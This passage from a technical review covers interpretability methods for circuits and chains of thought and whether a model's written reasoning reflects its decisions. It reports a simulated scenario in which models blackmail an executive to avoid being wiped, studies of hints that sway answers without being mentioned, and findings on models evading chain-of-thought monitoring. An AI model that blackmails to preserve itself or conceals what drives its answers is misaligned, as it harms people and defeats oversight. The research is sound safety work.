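
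Other conclusions in the same study were more robust. Sheng and Fu ranked several training conditions by the size of the circuits each produced, and the ranking stayed the same when they repeated the search. A comparison between conditions can therefore hold even if repeating the search changes the exact list of components.

### Rejecting unreliable connections

If a circuit changes with the settings, an analyst can report how reliable each connection is. *CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) does this for attribution graphs, the kind of diagram from which Goodfire picked its 18 "Lion King" neurons. These graphs are usually too large to read, so analysts prune them, and the resulting circuit depends on how strictly they prune.

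CIRCUS builds one graph and prunes it under B different settings. The stability score of a connection e is

s(e) = (number of pruned graphs that contain e) / B

Connections with a score of 1 form the *core*. Those that score at least 0.5 but less than 1 are *contingent*, and Parekh suggests reporting them as possible alternatives. The method rejects the rest as noise. With nine settings, a connection that survives in six of them has a score of 0.67 and is contingent, while one that survives in four has a score of 0.44 and is rejected.

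If one setting is stricter than the others in every respect, its pruned graph will be contained in all the other graphs, so the core will equal that graph. Parekh avoided this by using some settings with strict limits on components and loose limits on connections, and others with the reverse.

Parekh tested the method on short factual prompts, 50 for Gemma-2-2B and 20 for Llama-3.2-1B. On average, the nine pruned graphs for a prompt overlapped by only about a third. The core was about one-fortieth the size of all the pruned graphs combined, but its connections carried 81% of the full graph's total weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama.

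A patching test on 20 prompts gave more direct evidence. Parekh replaced the activations of the core's components with their values from a prompt with a different answer. This shifted the output towards that answer 57% as far as patching every component in the combined graphs did. Patching the same number of random components shifted it 20% as far.

A connection with a low score may still be important. In a smaller analysis with three settings, the rank correlation between a connection's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29. The scores also measure stability only under changes to the pruning. CIRCUS builds the graph once, so a connection can score 1 and still disappear if the analyst changes the prompt or the method for assigning weights in the graph.

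Requiring complete agreement can also remove interchangeable connections that matter, as it did on the copying task. Recording which connections tend to replace each other would help an analyst tell interchangeable connections from unreliable ones.

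## Resampling a model's written reasoning

A language model's written reasoning can change even when every setting stays the same, because the model picks each token partly at random. The chain of thought that a user reads is one of many that the model could have written for the same question.

A single sample of a model's reasoning cannot show which of its steps mattered. Suppose a model writes "Let me convert this to decimal" and then gets the right answer. The sentence made little difference if the model would have been right in 90% of runs whatever it wrote at that point, but it was decisive if the model would otherwise have been right in only 10%. The text looks the same in both cases, so an analyst has to resample from that point and count the answers to tell them apart.

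### One token that changes the answer

In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled answers by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 at every token. The model first wrote a base answer by always choosing the most probable token. At each position in that answer, they tried every token with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. They then weighted the final answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them. From this, they estimated how likely the model was, at each position, to end with each answer.

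In one example, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. Continuations sampled from points up to the 34th token most often ended with the correct answer, Robin Tunney. The base answer then continued with "Mia", and from there almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. Continuations from "Robin" ended very differently. Bigelow and colleagues call such a token a *forking token*.

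Both routes at a fork can be likely. In a physics question, GPT-3.5 wrote an equation that works out to 8.9, the correct answer, and then gave the answer as 9.8. The probability of starting the number with "9" was 54%, compared with 29% for "8". If the score of a route is its probability, the route margin at that token was 25 percentage points, so the model would often have given the other answer. Some forks were less obvious. In one arithmetic problem, the most common answer depended on whether the next token was an opening bracket or the word "by".

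A model can be uncertain about a token even when the choice doesn't change the reasoning that follows. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of a model uncertain whether to write "company" or "company's". Sampling continuations from each option distinguishes such cases from real forks, where the choice does change the reasoning.

Small chances of forking add up over a long answer. If each token has a 1% chance of sending the text towards a different outcome, a 150-token answer has only a 22% chance of avoiding every fork. Bigelow and colleagues estimated average chances between 13% and 33% on their seven tasks.

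However, 30 continuations per token give a noisy estimate of an answer's probability. If the true probability is 50%, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so neighbouring tokens can seem to differ when they do not. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) took up to 1,000 continuations per token from two newer models with 8 billion parameters. Most of the fluctuation disappeared, while the sharp changes at forks remained. A jagged curve from a small sample is therefore poor evidence that a model is sensitive to every word.

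### Measuring the effect of a sentence

Single tokens are often too small to count as steps of reasoning. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, resampled from the start of each sentence instead, with 100 continuations per sentence. They compared the answers when the model kept a sentence S with the answers when it wrote something else in its place:

importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | S replaced) ‖ p(answer | S kept) ]

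D_KL is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions p and q, it is the sum of p(a) × ln(p(a)/q(a)) over all answers a, and it is zero if p and q are identical.

When a model rewrites a sentence, it often repeats the same idea in other words, so the rewrite can't show what would have happened without that idea. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only replacements that differed in meaning. They turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning (an *embedding*) and compared the original's list with the replacement's using *cosine similarity*, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction. They counted a replacement as different if its similarity to the original was below the median in their data. They call the resulting measure *counterfactual importance*.

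One problem was to find how many binary digits are needed to write the base-16 number 66666. The answer is 19. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero is dropped. The model started towards 20, and its chance of being right fell steadily from the 6th sentence to the 12th. The 13th sentence stated a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the chance of a right answer rose sharply. An older method, which interrupts the model and forces an immediate answer, missed this sentence's importance because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across the 20 texts in the study, sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had more influence than the calculations, which often followed from a plan already made.

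### Ideas that come back

When an analyst replaces a sentence in a model's reasoning, its idea can return later in the text. Suppose a model writes a plan to threaten someone, and 80% of the continuations that keep the plan end in blackmail. The analyst replaces the plan with a different sentence. The plan returns in 90% of the new continuations, and 80% of those end in blackmail. It never returns in the other 10%, and only 20% of those end in blackmail.

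| | Share ending in blackmail | KL divergence from "plan kept" |
|---|---|---|
| Plan kept | 80% | 0 |
| Plan replaced once | 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74% | 0.011 |
| Plan absent throughout | 20% | 0.83 |

The plan's counterfactual importance score is only 0.011, even though blackmail is four times as common with the plan as without it. The score understates the plan's importance because the plan returns when the reasoning is resampled. The backup heads in GPT-2 small similarly made the name movers look less important than they were.

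Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, introduced two measures to deal with this. The first, *resilience*, is the number of resamplings needed before an idea stays away:

1. Resample the text from the target sentence onwards.
2. Find the sentence in the new text that is most similar to the target.
3. If its similarity is above the threshold, add one to the count and resample from that sentence.
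4. If it is not, stop. The count is the resilience score.

The second measure, *counterfactual++ importance*, uses the same KL divergence but includes only the continuations in which nothing similar to the original sentence appears later. In the example, it would be 0.83.

This second measure also has a weakness, because the continuations in which an idea stays absent are not a random sample. Something else may have led the model to make a polite appeal, which would remove both the plan and the blackmail, and the measure would count the whole difference as an effect of the plan. Some sentences are also linked to the outcome almost by definition, since a model can hardly send a threatening email without writing anything that resembles a plan to send one. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that an idea caused the outcome than a low score is that it did not.

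### Blackmail and the stated wish to survive

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a simulated scenario, devised by Anthropic researchers, in which the model plays a company's email assistant. The model reads that an executive will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that the same executive is having an affair. Some models threaten to reveal the affair, and their reasoning often includes statements like "My primary goal is survival." A reader would naturally take these statements to describe the model's motive.

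The researchers collected 20 texts that led to blackmail from each of four reasoning models and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Statements about survival were the easiest to remove, disappearing after about one to four resamplings, and their counterfactual++ importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher and were harder to remove. Ordinary counterfactual importance had given all types of sentence fairly similar scores, which would be expected if many of the removed ideas reappeared in the continuations.

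For an outcome split evenly between two options, a score of 0.003 corresponds to a shift of only about four percentage points. Two samples of 100 from that same distribution would differ by about 0.01 on average by chance. Scores so far below that level may mean that the outcome barely varied around these sentences, in which case almost any sentence would have scored close to zero. The contrast with planning sentences is therefore more informative than the score itself.

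Macar and colleagues suggest that the statements about survival are rationalisations that do not drive the decision. They also call this a null finding and say it does not settle whether the models were trying to preserve themselves. Removing a sentence leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, so a model could still act to prevent its shutdown without writing that this is its goal. The experiment shows that *stating* the motive made little difference, which is enough to make the statement a poor explanation of the decision.

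### Edits the model would not have written

Many earlier experiments tested a model's reasoning by inserting handwritten sentences into it. Macar and colleagues compared such *off-policy* edits with *on-policy* ones, which the model could plausibly have written at that point. To make an on-policy edit, they sampled many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt about the plan or concern about its ethics. The off-policy edits were written by hand, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in another context.

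Most off-policy edits barely changed how often the models chose blackmail or, in a second scenario, reported someone's misconduct. On-policy edits had larger and more consistent effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The researchers explain that models often ignore or correct a sentence that does not fit what they were writing. Inserting a handwritten sentence is like setting a neuron to zero in that both put the model in a state it would rarely reach by itself.

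The immediate effects differed less. The table shows how often the reasoning changed direction right after an edit, and how often it simply continued.

| Task | Changed direction: handwritten | Changed direction: on-policy | No effect: handwritten | No effect: on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 64.7% | 67.4% | 24.5% | 11.4% |
| Reporting misconduct | 78.5% | 87.4% | 14.0% | 7.1% |
| Mathematics | 64.7% | 55.1% | 9.2% | 32.3% |

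In the blackmail scenario, handwritten edits changed the direction of the reasoning almost as often as on-policy edits, but they rarely changed the final decision. Many of these changes in direction must have been temporary or led to the same decision by another route. In mathematics, handwritten edits changed the reasoning more often than on-policy edits did, so on-policy edits are not more effective for every task.

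On-policy edits may also work better because their content is more specific. One of the handwritten sentences was "Actually, I'm not sure about this", which could refer to anything. An on-policy example was "However, that's speculative", written directly after a speculative plan to obtain a passcode. Comparing on-policy sentences with equally specific handwritten ones would show how much of the difference in effect comes from their source.

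### A hint that the reasoning never mentions

A chain of thought can also omit something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They picked 40 problems on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more likely. For each, they chose one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint.

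They then copied the first sentence of this text into a prompt without the hint and had the model continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The test resembles patching, with text in place of activations. The share of continuations that gave the hinted answer usually rose gradually over the whole text, whereas it should have jumped at one sentence if that sentence alone had introduced the wrong answer. Texts written with the hint also contained the word "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests that the hint made the model less likely to reconsider. The researchers call this *nudged reasoning* and conclude that there may be no single false step for a reader to find.

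A gradual rise also occurs with reasoning that no hint has biased. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an informal replication, copied the same texts into two smaller models. In one of them, the share of hinted answers rose from 30% to 93%. Copying in correct reasoning, written without a hint, raised the share of correct answers by nearly as much, from 33% to 91%. Models seem to follow whatever reasoning they are given, so we can infer little about the hint from the size of the rise. A better control would use texts that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. If their influence also grew gradually, the pattern would be a feature of wrong reasoning in general.

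### Which sentences decide a job application

An analyst can also resample many texts once each instead of resampling one text many times. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B, asking it to decide whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job. They kept each résumé the same but varied the name to suggest a Black or White man or woman. For each of eight résumés, they generated 500 chains of thought per name and resampled once from every sentence. They then sorted the sentences into 32 groups by meaning and calculated the average change in the chance of an interview after a sentence from each group.

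Resampling separates sentences that affect the decision from those that only report it. "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a rejection 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the model was already going to reject the candidate. Sentences noting that the decision was only whether to offer an interview had some of the largest effects, raising the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points for one résumé. Sentences saying that the candidate was bilingual lowered that chance by 5.9 points for another résumé.

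A sentence's effect can be hard to guess from its wording. For four of the eight résumés, "So maybe he's overqualified" was among the sentences that most raised the chance of an interview, by 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points, even though the researchers list overqualification among the main reasons for rejection. Earlier sentences about seniority may have already lowered the chance, and "maybe" leaves the question open. The effect may also be noise, since the standard error is about 1.6 points if a group's sentences appear once in each of 2,000 texts.

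The model almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender in its reasoning, but the names affected which sentences it wrote. Sentences that were more common for Black women than for White men tended to raise the chance of an interview (correlation 0.25). In a separate statistical analysis, the presence or absence of different types of sentence accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between these two groups. That analysis did not use resampling, so the figure could include sentences that merely report a decision.

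### Can readers tell which steps matter?

Du, Hoyle and colleagues tested directly whether the text of a step reveals its importance. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026), they measure importance by a step's *advantage*, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(final answer | text including the step) − P(final answer | text before the step)

Unlike KL divergence, the advantage shows whether a step made the model's answer more or less likely, and it doesn't change when probability shifts between other answers.

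While solving a geometry problem, a model twice stopped to look for a mistake. The first time, it wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", and its chance of reaching its final answer did not change. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", and the chance rose from about 52% to about 94%. The second sentence exposed a sign error, though both look like routine checks.

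Du and colleagues sampled 50 continuations from every step of several thousand answers to mathematics problems. They called a step *consequential* if it very probably changed the chance of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. In the main test, which used answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter model, only about 2% of steps were consequential. They then asked other language models to read the text and rate how important each step was.

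The ratings received a score from 0 to 1 for how well they ranked consequential steps above the rest. Random ratings would score about 0.02. Even perfect knowledge of each step's true importance would score only about 0.6, because the measured importance is an estimate. The best model tested, with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.065.

Training models specifically for this task helped, but mainly when the final answer was wrong. Of the 0.5% of steps that these models ranked highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in wrong answers, compared with 8% to 16% in correct ones. Part of the gap may exist because the consequential step in a wrong answer is often the one that states the final answer, which is easy to spot.

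People may be no better at judging a step's influence from the text. In the 2025 study *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, 80 participants answered questions about which steps in a reasoning text depended on which others. They got 29% right, only slightly better than chance, and nobody did well. The task differed from rating importance, but both require a reader to infer influence from wording.

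The advantage of a step depends on what the model would have written otherwise, which the text does not show. A reader can see that a step is sensible, or even necessary to the argument, without knowing whether the model would have written it anyway. Stronger models than the ones Du and colleagues tested might be better at predicting this, especially if they have information about what the original model tends to write.

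### What resampling requires

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The texts in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Analysing one text with 100 continuations per sentence, each averaging about half the text's length, requires generating roughly 30 million tokens. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to studying texts afterwards than to monitoring a model as it works.

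Comparisons that use few continuations miss small effects. Du and colleagues calculate that comparing 50 continuations before a step with 50 after it reliably detects only changes of about 28 percentage points or more, and that detecting a 10-point change would take about 392 on each side. They therefore pool neighbouring steps when the chance of the final answer stays level between them. When they split their data in half, at least 97% of the consequential steps found in one half were also found in the other, compared with between 10% and 36% for a test that compared single steps.

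Pooling works less well when the change is gradual. When Du and colleagues simulated a steady rise over ten steps, their method attributed it to a single step 67% of the time. It could make the same mistake with a hint whose influence builds slowly. The smoothing method in *Forking Fast* also pools neighbouring positions, which made 30 continuations about as accurate as 100, but it did not help at the largest forks. *Forking Fast* reports that sampling only every 16th token effectively missed forks altogether.

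Resilience and both types of counterfactual importance also depend on the similarity threshold. In the blackmail example, a threshold that is too strict could miss paraphrases of the plan, so that half of the texts counted as free of it still contain it. 50% of these texts would then end in blackmail instead of 20%, and the plan's importance would fall from 0.83 to 0.22. If the threshold is too loose, unrelated sentences count as the plan returning, and few texts are left to compare. The median is a convenient threshold, but sentences on either side of it do not necessarily differ in meaning. Repeating the analysis at several thresholds would show whether the ranking of sentences depends on this choice.

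Finally, the outcome has to vary. Bogdan and colleagues used only problems that their model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and the résumé study used only cases with mixed decisions. When the outcome is nearly certain, the model also tends to write few sentences that differ from the original, so estimates of counterfactual importance depend on a handful of texts. Results from these cases may not apply to the many questions a model answers the same way every time.

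A step can be necessary even when it has a reliable score of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model that always evaluates a logical expression correctly. Each intermediate result may be needed for the answer, but its advantage is zero because the model would have produced it anyway. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) describe another source of zeros. They found that reasoning often reaches a point, well before its end, after which further steps do not change the probability of the answer.

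A hint in the prompt often makes the answer nearly certain before the reasoning begins, and resampling the reasoning will then find no step that matters. Du and colleagues asked a small model whether the people who wrote 100 online posts had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its answers contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt mentioned an expert's opinion, only 15% did. This is compatible with the gradual influence that Macar and colleagues found, because they had removed the hint from the prompt, so only the copied text could push the model towards the hinted answer.

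## Answers that stay the same when the written reasoning changes

When a hint settles a model's answer in advance, the chain of thought can vary from run to run while the answer stays the same. This is possible because attention heads can attend to the prompt as well as the reasoning while the model writes its answer. Information from the prompt can therefore reach the answer through the chain of thought (the *written route*) or without appearing in it (the *direct route*). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) illustrates the direct route with a misleading hint that changes a model's answer but barely changes the chain of thought, which never mentions the hint.

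### Testing for the written route

Let P be the prompt, C the chain of thought and A the answer. Jia and colleagues call a chain of thought faithful only if it meets three conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: H(A | C) is low. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, so someone who had read only the chain of thought could predict the answer.
- *Completeness*: I(P; A | C) is close to zero. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much the prompt would improve that person's prediction.
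- *Necessity*: changing C changes A.

"Sufficient" is a weaker term here than for a circuit, because the text only has to contain enough information to infer the answer, whether or not the model used it. Necessity concerns what the model used, so testing it requires an intervention.

A chain of thought can be sufficient without being necessary, as when a model recognises the answer to a sum at once and then writes out correct working. It can also be necessary but incomplete. For example, a model might need its written calculation to narrow five options down to two, then use a hint it doesn't mention to choose between them.

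For sufficiency, Jia and colleagues have a separate model predict the answer from the chain of thought. For the other two conditions, they block some of the original model's attention and compare its answer probabilities with the normal ones, using the KL divergence:

direct effect = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C) ]

necessity = D_KL[ p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P) ]

Suppose a model normally gives its answer to a two-option question with a probability of 90%. Blocking the answer's attention to the prompt lowers this to 85%, which is a direct effect of 0.011. Blocking its attention to the chain of thought instead lowers it to 50%, which is a necessity of 0.368, so the prompt affects the answer mostly through the chain of thought.

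Blocking attention to the prompt does not close the direct route completely. The model could attend to the prompt while it processed the words of its reasoning, so its activations at those words can carry information that the words don't express. A hint could influence the answer this way without appearing in the text, and the first measure would not detect it.

Jia and colleagues also propose gradient-based measures, which compare how sensitive the answer is to the prompt tokens and to the reasoning tokens. They checked their measures on difficult science questions where adding a hint had changed the answer. They used four other language models to judge whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B's did so 89.4% of the time and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's 54.3%. Qwen3-8B also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures, but as less faithful on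 the necessity measure above.

One possible reason is that the hint is in the prompt, so a model that openly follows it can still do so when its reasoning is hidden. The check is also weak. It compares only two models, so a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly.

### Seven ways to damage the reasoning

Editing the written reasoning tests more directly whether it is necessary for the answer. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) tested nine open-weight reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on 600 competition mathematics problems, 231 science problems and 326 logic problems, all of which every model had solved. They cut each chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, made one of seven changes there, and had the same model continue eight times,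 producing about 2.9 million continuations in total.

The table describes the changes and shows how much longer or shorter the reasoning became in three of the models.

| Change | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a step written by another model | +14% | +1% | +8% |
| Paraphrase all the reasoning so far | −37% | −62% | −44% |
| Insert random characters into the last step | +111% | +6% | +6% |
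| Replace the last step with a Wikipedia paragraph | +665% | +54% | +167% |
| Add a faulty step | +32% | +10% | +16% |
| Insert an invented mathematical fact | +66% | +15% | +18% |
| Replace the last step with the start of reasoning on another topic | +146% | +22% | +35% |

A model is *majority-robust* on a problem if at least five of the eight continuations reach the right answer. Most of the models were majority-robust on nearly every problem after every type of change. For changes made 30% of the way through the reasoning, the rate was 99.3% for QwQ-32B, 94.0% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 65.3% for the smallest model. Two of the largest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five faulty steps separated by some of the models' own reasoning.

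The smallest model's 65.3% may overstate the damage from the edits. A model that solved a problem once will not necessarily solve it in five of eight further attempts, so the fair comparison is with continuations of the unedited text.

Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote about five times as much after any change, including 404% more after a harmless added step, so something other than repairing damage must have lengthened its reasoning. The other eight models wrote at most 14% more after that step. Averages across all nine models therefore exaggerate how much recovery typically lengthens the reasoning, although the Wikipedia paragraph lengthened it by more than half in every model.

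### Repaired, or never needed

When a model answers correctly despite a damaged reasoning step, it may have relied on the step and repaired it, or it may not have needed the step because the prompt and the rest of the reasoning were enough.

When researchers change a model's written reasoning, the model often appears to repair it in the text that follows. Von Recum and colleagues inserted a false rule about multiplying by nine while R1-Distill-Qwen-14B was working on a problem about a two-digit number. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and returned to the equation in the problem. About 15% of sentences in unedited reasoning expressed doubt. This share rose sharply after most kinds of change and returned to normal within about five sentences.

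Paraphrasing, by contrast, removed expressions of doubt from the earlier text, and the models then continued in the same confident style, expressing doubt in only about 8% of sentences. On the mathematics problems, it also lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even though it kept the content the same. Von Recum and colleagues conclude that doubt is a central part of how models recover. However, paraphrasing also made the reasoning much shorter, so the models may have done worse because they stopped too early.

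In a more direct test on the logic problems, the researchers added the word "Wait" after each change. When they had inserted reasoning on another topic near the beginning, adding "Wait" raised majority robustness by 20.5 percentage points on average. Some models had evidently been following the wrong topic and returned to the problem when prompted to reconsider. After faulty steps and false facts, adding "Wait" raised robustness by only about one point or less, perhaps because the models had already noticed the errors or because the errors didn't matter.

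A model's written doubt does not prove that it had an error to correct. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also wrote "Wait" after a correct step from another model, then decided the step was right. It could just as easily comment on a paragraph about the American Civil War that would never have affected its answer.

Switching models partway through the reasoning gives some support to the second explanation. When QwQ-32B continued edited reasoning that the smallest model had begun, it was majority-robust on 97.1% of problems. When the smallest model continued QwQ-32B's reasoning, the figure was 67.1%, barely higher than when it continued its own. Robustness therefore depends much more on the ability of the model that finishes the reasoning than on the text it continues, which is expected if strong models can solve the problem again from the prompt.

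Forcing an immediate answer would help separate the two explanations. Suppose a model answers correctly 90% of the time when stopped after an intact step. If it is still 90% accurate when stopped after a damaged version of that step, it did not need the step. If its accuracy drops to 40% but returns to 90% when it is free to continue, the later text made up for the damage. An analyst could then resample the continuation and keep only versions without the correction. Lower accuracy in those versions would suggest that the correction mattered, much as freezing the backup heads in GPT-2 small showed that they took part in the repair.

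A faulty step that leads to one particular wrong answer would also be informative. If the step implies 47 and the right answer is 42, an analyst could track the probability of 47 sentence by sentence. A temporary rise would show that the model started to use the faulty step and then abandoned it.

A model may need its written reasoning as a whole even if it does not need a particular step. Von Recum and colleagues let the models continue reasoning after every change, so the models could work out the answer again in the new text. Their results show that individual steps are often replaceable, but they do not establish how often models reach answers directly, without relying on the written reasoning.

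### An answer first and a rationale afterwards

When a model writes its answer before its explanation, the written explanation can't influence the answer. *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses this order in MATCHA, a method that looks for small changes to a question that leave the answer correct but make the explanation wrong.

MATCHA first inserts random tokens into the question. It then uses gradients to find which of them matter most and what to replace them with, in order to maximise

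L = L_c − λL_a

L_c measures how much the change shifts the model's probabilities for the words of the explanation, L_a measures the same shift for the text up to and including the answer, and λ adjusts for the lengths of the two parts. One language model filters out replacements that alter the meaning of the question, and another checks whether the new explanation is wrong. A second version slightly alters the numbers that represent the words inside the model instead of the words themselves.

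In one example, Joan has 9 balloons, Sally has 5 and Jessica has 2, and DeepSeek-R1-7B correctly answers 16. MATCHA added several meaningless fragments, including "amps-bal" just before Jessica's name. The model still answered 16, but its explanation counted "Amps-bal" as a fourth person with 2 balloons and reached a total of 18, followed by a remark that this did not match the answer. The calculation in the explanation therefore did not produce the 16.

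Jiang and colleagues found that such mismatches were easier to produce on multi-step and commonsense questions than on logical ones. Some of the altered questions also caused mismatches in OpenAI's GPT models, even though the method had not used those models' internals. The researchers take these results as support for the *decoupling hypothesis*, that a correct answer often comes with a fragile explanation that did not cause it.

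That interpretation fits explanations that people request after a decision. It is less convincing for models that reason before answering, because MATCHA's format prevents the explanation from affecting the answer. The search penalises changes that disturb the answer and counts only cases where it stays correct, so the stability of the answers is not a finding. The fragments in the balloon question are obvious, and a person might also wonder whether "amps-bal" was somebody's name, although the researchers describe the changes as imperceptible.

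### Harmless rewording can change the answer

Even natural changes to a question can alter a model's answer when no search is used to protect that answer. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made 677 pairs of grade-school mathematics problems from a standard test set. The second version changed the characters' names in 341 pairs and the number format in the other 336, such as from "$5" to "5 dollars". They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and always selected the most probable token, so random sampling could not cause any of the differences.

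They counted a *flip* when a model solved the original problem but not the reworded one.

| Model | All pairs | New names | New number format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% |

These are shares of all the pairs, including problems the model got wrong in their original form, so the rate among problems it could solve is higher. The count also leaves out changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so it does not measure how much rewording lowered overall accuracy. The 63.1% figure is surprisingly high for a change as small as replacing a dollar sign. The scoring program may have misread some answers, so it is worth checking that they changed in value and not just in format.

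The internal causes of the flips also differed between models. For 60 flips per model, Han and colleagues replaced the activations at the words that differed with their values from the original problem, one layer at a time. Patching a single layer in this way restored the right answer in 43 cases in Llama-3-8B, 3 in Mistral-7B and none in Qwen2.5-7B, where the effect of the rewording seems to be spread across many layers.

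Differences between the experiments may explain why these results contrast with the reasoning models' near-perfect recovery from much worse damage. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that all their models had solved, tested models trained to write long chains of thought, and required only five right answers out of eight. They also left the question intact, so a model could always return to it if its reasoning went wrong. The three models that Han and colleagues tested are small and date from 2023 and 2024, so current systems may change their answers much less often, but an analyst cannot assume that answers will be stable.

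### Right answers after reasoning about another problem

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) examined how well a model can perform when the text before its answer is irrelevant. They trained models with 124 million parameters on artificial word problems about quantities such as the number of organs in each manatee. A program generates these problems, so it can also check that each reasoning step uses quantities already defined, that these are the right quantities for that step, that the arithmetic is correct, and that the last step defines the quantity in the question. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts.

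One model was trained on correct reasoning and another on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems. The second model learned to write steps that belonged to some other problem, and none of its reasoning passed the check. Yet it correctly answered 82% of problems that were no longer than those in its training data.

| Operations needed | Correct reasoning in training | Swapped reasoning in training |
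|---|---|---|
| Up to 15 (the training range) | 100.0% | 81.7% |
| 15 | 98.8% | 19.9% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 16.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 17.4% |

The 82% comes mainly from short problems. The model trained on swapped reasoning solved nearly all problems with up to four operations and most of those with five to seven, but only 30% of the longest, which had eleven. A program that always answered zero would get about 15%. Matching the swapped reasoning to the number of operations in the problem made almost no difference, so the model was not relying on length as a clue.

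Since the written reasoning was about a different problem, the model must have computed the short answers internally. The text may still have helped, because each extra token gives a transformer more computation. Training a third model to answer with no intermediate text would show how much this extra computation contributes.

Invalid reasoning can be informative, however. Another model learned from reasoning with 10% of the text shuffled. None of its reasoning passed the check, but it solved 60.1% of 23-operation problems, slightly more than the model trained on correct reasoning. Most of the useful content had survived the shuffling. With 30% shuffled, accuracy fell to 27.8%.

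Even for the model trained on correct reasoning, 31.6% of right answers on the hardest problems followed invalid reasoning. More than half of these invalid texts had correct form and arithmetic and failed only because a step used the wrong quantities, which a reader could easily miss. Some of the failures may be minor, since the check rejects a step that uses the wrong quantity even if it has the same value as the right one.

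Puduppully and colleagues caution that invalid written reasoning does not show that the model did no useful reasoning internally, and that they did not measure whether the text faithfully recorded the model's computation. They also reject the conclusion that chains of thought do not matter. Their results show that a right answer does not establish that the reasoning before it is valid, especially on problems harder than those in training.

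### How much current models can solve without writing

The small models could manage about seven operations without relevant text. The limit for the strongest language models is far higher and rising. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published new measurements in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out its working. The previous best among the models AISI had tested was about 6 minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a broader set of tasks and estimated roughly 15 to 40 minutes for tasks the model solves half the time. This estimate is uncertain because the model solved almost everything in the set.

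Further progress in *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, will probably raise the limit on what models can work out without writing again. Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI report in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models which predict text better after pretraining also reason better without writing. Some changes to the models' architecture had the same effect.

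A model that can answer without written reasoning may still use the reasoning it writes. *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?* (2026) reports that larger models follow their written steps more, whatever training they receive after pretraining. An analyst can ask the model the same question with no reasoning allowed. If it fails, it probably needs at least the extra computation that writing provides, though the results from the small models show that the words themselves may be irrelevant. If it succeeds, it can answer without written reasoning, and only intervening on that reasoning can show whether the model used it.

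## Whether an explanation must be unique to be trusted

A model that can answer without its written reasoning has at least two possible routes to the answer, and circuit searches have found far more than two for some tasks. Researchers disagree about whether this makes any single explanation unsafe to rely on. Some judge an explanation only by what people can do with it. Others want stricter tests that only one explanation can pass, a report of every explanation that passes, or an estimate with a stated uncertainty.

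### Judging an explanation by its results

Méloux and colleagues found tens of thousands of valid explanations for one tiny network, but they do not conclude that an explanation must be unique. They describe a stance they call pragmatic, in which an explanation is good enough if it predicts the model's behaviour, lets people control the model or helps them make decisions.

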